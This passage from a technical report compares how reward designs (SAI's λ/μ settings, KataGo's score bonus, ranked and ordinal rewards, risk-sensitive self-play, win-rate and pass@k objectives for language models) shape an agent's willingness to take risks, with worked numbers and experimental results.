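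Here α is the player's expected margin on the board before komi, k is the komi (positive for White and negative for Black), and β measures the network's confidence in that margin. Suppose α + k is 6, so the player expects to win by 6 points. The win probability is then 77% if β is 0.2 and over 99.99% if β is 2. The curve is close to the normal curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β, which is 9 points when β is 0.2 and 0.9 when β is 2.

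The network has to learn both numbers from wins and losses alone, because its training data doesn't include the final margin. Each result shows only whether the margin was above or below that game's komi. If a player is 30 points ahead, they will win nearly all games at ordinary values of komi, so the network can't learn from those games whether the lead is 20 points or 40.

SAI gets round this by *branching* some of its training games. Each position has a 2% chance of starting an extra game, with the komi reset to make the position even by the network's estimate. If the network estimates that Black is 30 points ahead on the board, White gets 30 points of komi. If Black keeps winning such games, the estimate was too low. About a third of SAI's training games are branches. In earlier experiments on a 7-by-7 board, Morandin and colleagues couldn't get accurate estimates without branching. With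 it, α plus komi was typically within half a point of the true margin near the end of a game.

### Making SAI play for points

Once the network has learned the whole curve, the search can use a different part of it. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, moves the program's view of the current position towards an even game:

adjusted win probability = λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × actual win probability

SAI finds the imaginary bonus or penalty that would produce the adjusted figure, then applies it to every position in the search. A second setting, μ, which can't exceed λ, gives another bonus or penalty in the same way, and the search averages the curve between the two.

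With both settings at 0, SAI plays only to win. With both at 1, it always treats the current position as even and tries to gain every point it can. This has the same effect as dynamic komi, but SAI can calculate the adjustment from its curve instead of searching for it.

Suppose SAI predicts a 20-point win with a β of 0.3, and compares a move that keeps that margin with one that cuts it to 18.

| λ | μ | Imaginary penalty | Value, keeping 20 | Value, keeping 18 | Difference |
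|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 99.75% | 99.55% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.4 points | 74.9% | 62.1% | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0 | average over 0 to 20 | 88.5% | 82.8% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 points | 50.0% | 35.4% | 14.6 |

A search can easily overlook a difference of 0.2 percentage points, but not one of 12.8.

### What the extra points cost SAI

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on a 9-by-9 board, with three strong networks and 400 games per setting. The equal opponent in the table is the same network playing only to win. The weaker opponent is an early network from SAI's training, which they judged stronger than a strong amateur but below professional level.

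| λ, μ | Wins as White, equal opponent | Wins as Black, equal opponent | Wins as White, weaker opponent | Average winning margin as White, weaker opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 30.0% | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 61.8% | 22.5% | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| 1, 0 | 57.3% | 11.5% | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| 1, 0.5 | 50.8% | 0.5% | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| 1, 1 | 43.8% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Against the weaker opponent, setting λ to 1 and μ to 0 more than doubled White's winning margin and cost almost no wins. Against an equal opponent, the same setting cost White 12 percentage points and Black more than 18. (The margins are averages over won games only, so they don't show how much the program gained or lost over all its games.)

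Black probably collapses because it starts about half a point behind but treats the position as even. The games used a komi of 7.5, and SAI estimates that 7 would be fair on this board. If Black treats the position as even, it has no reason to take risks to gain the missing half point, so it can play well and still lose narrowly almost every time.

The remedy is to play for points only when ahead. Morandin and colleagues tried using the adjusted values only when SAI's win probability was above 50%. With λ at 1 and μ at 0.5, this raised Black's wins against an equal opponent from under 1% to 26.8%. Against the weaker opponent, White with λ at 0.5 and μ at 0 won 97.7% of games, by an average of 17.7 points. When it played only to win, it won 97.2%, by an average of 7.5 points. This was the best tradeoff in these tests, since SAI won by about 10 more points on average without losing more games.

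Playing for points while behind did help in one extreme case, where the strong networks played White and gave the weaker one two extra stones, with a komi of 6.5. Setting λ to 0.5 raised the win rates of two of the three strong networks from less than 5% to 12.0% and 22.5%. It made no noticeable difference to the third, and setting λ to 1 didn't help any of them further. An imaginary bonus probably helps here because it reduces saturation, so SAI plays sensible moves and keeps the deficit small enough for a weaker opponent's mistake to matter. With less severe handicaps, the effect was inconsistent.

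Two strong amateurs also noticed the difference when they reviewed 20 wins by SAI (λ = 1, μ = 0) and 20 by Leela Zero, without knowing which program had played. Both programs played White against the same weaker network. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. The reviewers found no wasteful moves in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. But SAI won 194 of the 200 games its sample came from, while Leela Zero won all 200 of its games.

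SAI also beat a Japanese professional 3–0 and won four of five games against a top Korean amateur, the last with a 6-point penalty. It played these matches only to win, so they are evidence of its general strength and its handling of komi, but not of how well the settings meant to increase its winning margin work.

### Rewarding the rank of a result

With both KataGo and SAI, someone has to choose how much points matter. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this choice in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*. Their method needs only a ranking of possible results from worst to best, with every win above every loss. The reward for a result is the share of recent self-play games that ended worse for that side. A result better than 80% of recent ones earns 0.8.

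These rewards change as the program improves, so a network that learned to predict them would soon be out of date. The network instead predicts how the game will end, and the search converts the prediction into a reward using the latest games. Schmidt and colleagues give an example in which the network predicts a 60% chance of winning in 11 moves, a 35% chance of losing in 14, and a 5% chance of a draw. If F is the current reward for each result, the position is worth

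0.60 × F(win in 11) + 0.35 × F(loss in 14) + 0.05 × F(draw)

They tested the method on the *opposition game*, where two chess kings start at opposite ends of a 3-by-9 board. A player wins by reaching the other end or capturing the other king. The game has no points, so the second aim was to win quickly and lose slowly.

A program rewarded only for winning had trouble finishing games against a perfect opponent, and never learned to resist as long as possible in lost positions. The program with ranked rewards started slowly, because it had no useful results to compare at first, but then learned to play perfectly. A program with a hand-made bonus for speed learned quickly, but the test favoured it by scoring every program with that same bonus.

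The order of results seems to guarantee that the program will never risk a win to gain a larger margin. That is true of finished games, but the search averages the rewards of possible endings. Suppose the method were used in Go, and a narrow loss had a rank of 0.48, a narrow win 0.52 and a large win 0.95. The program can take a certain narrow win, or a gamble that gives a large win with probability p and a narrow loss otherwise. It prefers the gamble if

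0.95p + 0.48(1 − p) > 0.52

which is true whenever p is above about 8.5%. The program would give up a certain win for a gamble that loses nine times out of ten.

Schmidt and colleagues offer a version that adds a gap between the rewards for wins and losses. An agent might have to choose between a certain half-point win and a gamble that either wins by 40 points or loses by half a point. With the gap they tested, and wins and losses equally common, the gamble would need to succeed about 56% of the time for the agent to take it. KataGo would need about 88%. A larger gap makes the agent less willing to risk a win, but choosing its size again means deciding how much the margin matters.

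A program could also compare win probabilities first and use the margin only to break exact ties. It would then never give up any estimated chance of winning for a larger margin, but estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the margin would rarely matter. This problem couldn't show up in the opposition game because the game is small enough to play perfectly, and a perfect player never has to choose between a faster win and a more certain one. Schmidt and colleagues suggest Go as a future test.

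### Which design suits which use?

When a program is behind, all three designs can make it gamble less than one that plays only to win. KataGo gambles only when the chance of success is reasonable. SAI gambles freely when λ is 0 and less as λ rises, but it can switch to playing only to win whenever it falls behind. The ranked reward's effect depends on which results are common. If a program has recently been losing by about 10 points, reducing a 12-point loss to 8 would move it past many recent results, so it might choose that over a small chance of winning.

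When KataGo is ahead, it trades a little safety for points at a nearly fixed rate. SAI's risk depends on its settings and its opponent, since the same settings barely reduced its chance of winning against a weak player but reduced it substantially against an equal one. Ranked rewards are the most dangerous when the lead is narrow, unless the gap between the rewards for winning and losing is large.

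In handicap games, a program has to choose good moves from far behind and judge which complications will confuse its opponent. KataGo's moving centre and SAI's imaginary bonus help with the first problem, but neither takes the opponent into account. To address the second, as lightvector explains in *KataGo new run*, some of KataGo's later training games gave one side more search and the other a head start, and the network's input identified which side was which. The stronger side learned to complicate the game and the weaker side to keep it simple. KataGo also stopped invading all four corners at the start of handicap games, perhaps because that settled the position too early.

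KataGo's handicap setting, which depends on this training, changes the program's forecast of how the game will go but not the reward. KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, leaves the automatic adjustment off for game analysis so that the estimates aren't biased towards one side.

A program used for teaching should be able to estimate how many points a mistake lost, even in a one-sided game. KataGo and SAI can both do this, but their estimates are best when the game is close. hakuseki (2022), in *Board evaluations unbiased by komi*, describes a position in which Black has a stone in each corner and White moves next. With no komi, KataGo put Black 45.7 points ahead. With a komi of 47, it put Black 0.2 points ahead, which implies a lead of 47.2 before komi. A reply in the thread recommends adjusting komi until the win probability is close to 50%. Students also need to see the win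 probability. In Gomoto's thread, xela warned that people who study only the scores may learn risky habits.

### Later changes to KataGo's search

Leela Zero Score may have suffered from a mismatch between the size of its rewards and the bonus its search gave to seldom-tried moves. KataGo's developers later dealt with this problem. KataGo's notes on its methods describe a search that measures how widely rewards vary in each position and adjusts the bonus to match.

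The search also uses the network's predictions of its own short-term errors, which are low in calm positions and rise sharply during fights. It gives less weight to positions with high predicted error. Together, the two changes added about 50 Elo points over a well-tuned earlier version. They use uncertainty to improve the program's estimates, without changing how much risk it accepts.

### How accurate are KataGo's endgames?

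Husna and Müller found in a 2024 test that KataGo doesn't play endgames perfectly, even with the bonus for points. Using its strong network and a short search of 100 positions, KataGo found a correct move in 73.6% of the 22 original puzzles and 98.3% of a larger, easier set, where many positions had several correct moves. Searching up to a thousand times longer improved the results at first and then made them worse.

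The solver also identified the moves that gain the most in their own part of the board. Spight had such moves in mind when he criticised AlphaGo for taking 1 point instead of 1.25. Where one such move was clearly best, KataGo kept the best overall result in 97.6% of positions from the larger set, but chose the locally best move in only 85%. In another set, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win. The bonus for points wouldn't necessarily correct this, because a smaller local gain can still lead to the same final score.

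The test didn't include a program that plays only to win, so it can't show whether KataGo's bonus improved its endgames. It also used an older network. KataGo's training site released stronger ones in March and April 2026.

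## How else can a reward signal set an agent's attitude to risk?

KataGo's bonus and SAI's settings change how much the margin counts. A designer can also build a preference for or against risk directly into the objective. This preference usually stays the same throughout the game, whereas an outcome-optimal agent takes more or less risk as the score and the time left change.

### Bold and cautious players in one population

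In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained groups of agents with different built-in attitudes to risk to produce a variety of playing styles. An agent that trains only against copies of itself can get stuck in one style and then lose to opponents who play differently.

Their method changes how an agent learns V, its estimate of the reward still to come from a situation. After each step, the agent compares V with the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next situation. Call the difference δ. Ordinary learning moves V by the average of δ. Jiang and colleagues give good and bad surprises different weights:

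change in V ∝ average of [τ · max(δ, 0) + (1 − τ) · min(δ, 0)]

The risk level τ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the agent learns ordinary averages. V approaches the best possible result as τ approaches 1, and the worst as τ approaches 0.

Take the risky last move from the start of the report, which gains 4 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses 4. V settles where the weighted surprises cancel:

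0.3τ(4 − V) = 0.7(1 − τ)(V + 4)

The risky move is then worth −3.6 to an agent with τ = 0.1, −1.6 to one with τ = 0.5 and +2.4 to one with τ = 0.9. The safe move always gains 1 point, so it is worth 1 to all three, and only the agent with τ = 0.9 chooses the risky move.

Jiang and colleagues first tried the rule on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a flag without stepping in water while a strong wind often pushed it off course. Agents with τ at 0.8 or 0.9 took the shortest route, along the water's edge, while those with τ between 0.2 and 0.4 took the longest way round. At 0.1, the agent was so cautious that it didn't always reach the flag.

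They then trained populations of five agents, whose risk levels (τ) started at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Each agent played against current and past versions of the whole population. When an agent's Elo rating fell too far behind, it copied a stronger agent's network and risk level, then randomly changed that level by up to 0.2. The two test games were Slimevolley, a simple volleyball game, and Sumoants, in which two four-legged robots try to knock each other over or out of a ring. The table shows how often the best agent from the mixed population won.

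| Opponent's training | Slimevolley | Sumoants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play by a single agent | 64% | 67% |
| Population without different risk levels | 56% | 63% |
| DvD, which adds a reward for variety | 48% | 54% |
| PSRO, which picks opponents using game theory | 53% | 53% |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because it separates the effect of the risk levels from the effect of having a population. Each figure comes from 200 games and has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the gain is clear in Sumoants but doubtful in Slimevolley. The results against DvD and PSRO are close to even, although PSRO took almost three times as long to train. Jiang and colleagues entered only the best of three training runs for each method, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

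No single risk level (τ) was best in both games. In Sumoants, the more cautious agent generally won. In Slimevolley, an agent with τ at 0.4 beat one at 0.2 in 97% of games, but both were about even with an agent at 0.6. The mixed populations ended up with risk levels between 0.2 and 0.4 in Sumoants and between 0.3 and 0.7 in Slimevolley.

### Why a fixed attitude can't switch sides

An agent with a fixed τ that is rewarded for points makes the same choice on the last move whatever the score. Adding the current lead to every possible result shifts the value of both moves by the same amount, so the agent still prefers the same move. In the last-move example, the agent gambles at every score if τ is above about 0.8 and always plays safe if τ is lower. It should gamble when 2 points behind and play safe when 2 ahead, but no fixed τ produces both choices. The exponential reward that Kane and Simmons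 used to prepare a risk-seeking policy has the same limitation, because a lead multiplies the value of every option by the same factor.

Rewarding wins instead of points makes the agent take more risk when losing and less when winning again, but then a built-in taste for risk can only do harm. An agent with τ at 0.9 still picks the likelier win on the last move. Earlier in the game, it overvalues moves that make its chance of winning more uncertain. For example, it might have to choose between a position with a 50% chance of winning and a coin toss that leads to a position with either an 80% or a 10% chance. If one more chance event then decides each position, and we count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the learning rule values the 50% position at 0.90 and the toss at 0.93. The agent chooses the toss and wins 45% of games instead of 50%.

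An agent rewarded for points would take more risk when losing and less when winning only if τ depended on the score and the time left. Jiang and colleagues adjust τ between rounds of training, based on ratings, and leave matching it to the opponent for future work. Kane and Simmons's agent changed its risk during play by switching between ready-made policies. But a designer who could work out the right τ for every score would already know how to play for the win, which an agent can learn for itself from a win/loss reward. Built-in risk attitudes seem more useful for producing varied training opponents than for deciding how much risk to take in a match.

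### Learning from comparisons alone

For some tasks, nobody can define a sensible score, but a judge can say which of two attempts went better. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) studies agents that learn only from such comparisons. The agent makes several attempts from the same starting point. Each attempt gets +1 for every other attempt it beats, −1 for every one it loses to and 0 for every tie, and the average of these numbers replaces the reward.

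One reason to train an agent on comparisons is that they can be more accurate than scores. When Yu used language models to judge a simulated moon landing, their comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their scores from 0 to 10. But a comparison records only who won, so the agent still faces the same choice between winning often and scoring well on average.

Yu's example has a safe action that always earns 0 and a gamble that earns +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is

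0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

so an agent that maximises average reward plays safe. In comparisons, the gamble beats the safe action 90% of the time and loses 10% of the time, which gives it a score of

0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The 0.8 is the probability of winning the comparison minus the probability of losing it, so an action that won 80% of the time and lost 20% would score 0.6. Training would favour that action too. The agent learns to gamble, and would do so even if the rare loss were 20,000 instead of 20.

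Comparisons favour frequent small wins and ignore the size of rare losses, but they don't favour variance in general. If the gamble is reversed, so that it loses 1 point with probability 0.9 and gains 20 otherwise, the variance is still 39.69 and the average is now +1.1, but the agent refuses it because its comparison score is −0.8. Frequent small wins with rare large losses suit a player who is slightly behind.

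Numerical rewards don't always prevent the problem. GRPO, a common method for training language models, scores each attempt by how many standard deviations it lies above or below its group's average. In Yu's tests, the agent trained with GRPO chose the gamble in all 20 runs. Dividing by the standard deviation caused this. In a group of four safe attempts and four gambles, each gamble scores +1 if they all succeed. If one gamble loses 20 points, that attempt scores only about −2.6. When Yu left out the division, the agent played safe.

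Comparisons also don't automatically teach an agent to win a match. In Yu's method for longer tasks, the judge compares what happened from a given moment onwards, so points scored earlier don't count. On the last move of the report's first example, the risky move gains more than the safe one 30% of the time and less 70% of the time, so its comparison score is −0.4 whatever the margin. The agent therefore learns to play safe even when that guarantees defeat. If the judge compares only the results of the match, with two losses counting as a tie, the risky move scores +0.3 for an agent 2 points behind and −0.7 for one 2 points ahead. The agent then correctly learns to take the risk when behind and play safe when ahead.

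Using only comparisons gave mixed results on standard control tasks. Yu's agents did better than PPO, a standard method that uses numerical rewards, at landing a simulated spacecraft. But PPO scored about three times as much as the basic comparison method at making a simulated cheetah run. Yu warns that comparisons alone give too little weight to rare large losses.

### Win rate as a goal for language models

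Developers often train language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate should be the basis for understanding all such training. They set two conditions for a measure of a model's quality. First, if the model always gives one response and its rival always gives another, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Second, the measure must weight each response by how often the model gives it.

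Only one family of measures provably meets both conditions. Each measure in the family is the average of h(p) over all pairs of responses, where p is the probability that people prefer the model's response and h is an increasing function. If h leaves p unchanged, the measure is the ordinary win rate.

The choice of h matters for risk. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, each response has a hidden reward r, and the probability that it beats a response with reward r′ is

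p = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r′)))

If h is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), then h(p) = r − r′, and the measure is the average reward minus a constant. So average reward belongs to the same family as win rate, and the proof doesn't establish which to maximise.

Yu's gamble shows that win rate and average reward can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose the rival's responses all have a reward of 0. A model whose responses also have a reward of 0 wins 50% of comparisons. A model whose responses have a reward of +1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise wins 0.9 × 73.1%, or 65.8%, even though its average reward is lower, at −1.1. This happens because once people almost never prefer a response, making it worse hardly lowers the win rate.

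Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the same language model is best for every h. It gives the highest-reward response to each prompt so, like a perfect Go player, it doesn't have to trade one kind of success for another. Real models can't always produce that response, so the choice of h matters for them. In the experiments, though, methods that optimise win rate did worse than the theory suggests because they are hard to train, and training success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

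The proof applies when comparisons are the only evidence. If a developer knows from another source that some bad responses do far more damage than others, the proof gives no reason to ignore that.

### The best of several attempts

A programmer can ask a language model for eight solutions and keep the one that passes the tests. Only the best attempt matters, so training for this use rewards variance directly. Suppose one model's work is always worth 0.5, while a second model's is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The second model's best result is worth 0 only if every attempt fails, so its expected value with k attempts is 1 − 0.6^k.

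| Attempts | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

For normally distributed scores with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected best of k attempts is m + c·s, where c is about 0.56 for two attempts, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. A model rewarded for its best attempt therefore breaks even when it gives up c/(2s) points of mean score per unit of added variance. A player who expects to lose by c standard deviations breaks even at the same rate. If s is 10 points, a model with two attempts should give up as much mean score for variance as a player who expects to lose by 5.6 points, and a model with eight attempts as much as one who expects to lose by 14.2.

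*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) describes a training rule that credits an attempt for the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 other attempts, less a baseline that doesn't depend on its own score. An attempt that beats none of them therefore gets the same credit however bad it is, just as an outcome-optimal agent gets the same reward for a heavy defeat as for a narrow one.

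If the attempts come one after another, the right amount of risk depends on the best result so far. When that is 0, the steady model's next attempt raises it by 0.5 on average and the erratic model's by 0.4. When it is already 0.3, the average gains are 0.2 and 0.28. Success makes risk more attractive here because a bad attempt can't take away the earlier result, whereas a leader in a match has reason to take less risk. Training for independent attempts can't teach a model to adjust its risk in this way, because the model isn't given the results of its other attempts.

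When each attempt is either right or wrong, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a single problem, raising the chance of success on one attempt always raises pass@k. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the two can conflict when one model has to solve many problems. Suppose a change to the model lowers its success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 80% and raises it on a hard one from 10% to 15%. Its average success rate on one attempt falls from 50% to 47.5%. With eight attempts, its average rises from 78% to 86%, because it still almost always solves the easy problem and solves the hard one more often.

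Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, found this trade-off in two small open models on a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Trained for | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | one attempt | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | best of eight | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | one attempt | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | best of eight | 48.6% | 61.9% |

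They also report that changing k during training can improve both figures. Risk-seeking training can help on a single attempt because it leads a model to solutions it would otherwise miss. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replaced the average reward with

(1/β) · log(average of exp(βr))

This approaches the average as β nears zero and the maximum as β grows. With β set to 2, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 26.6% to 28.6% with one attempt and from 45.3% to 48.3% with 32, averaged over six tests. A smaller model gained 4.5 percentage points with 32 attempts but lost 0.1 with one.

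The trade-off is understandably milder at β = 2 than under pass@8. With β = 2, a small improvement on a problem the model solves 10% of the time counts about four times as much as the same improvement on one it solves 90% of the time. Under pass@8, it counts nearly five million times as much, so mistakes on easy problems have almost no effect on training.

A fixed k or β still builds in one attitude to risk. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead combines every possible reward threshold and gives more weight to levels the model rarely reaches, so the emphasis shifts as the model improves. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) varies β with the situation, in a system that searches for a single outstanding result, such as a faster piece of code. Its tree search rates a starting point by the best result found from it rather than the average, which suits a problem with no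 opponent where one success is enough. Against an opponent, this would mean assuming the most helpful reply every time, a worse mistake than AlphaGo's pointless threats.

Sometimes the worst attempt matters instead. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. For both cases, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, first give each response a rank u against the original model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. To train for the best of four attempts, they reward e^(10u), which makes a top response worth about 150 times as much as a median one. To train against repeated attacks, they reward −e^(−10u), so the model gains almost only by avoiding the worst responses. Compared with the best existing methods, this raised win rates by up to 8% when the best attempt counted and up to 5% when the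 worst did.
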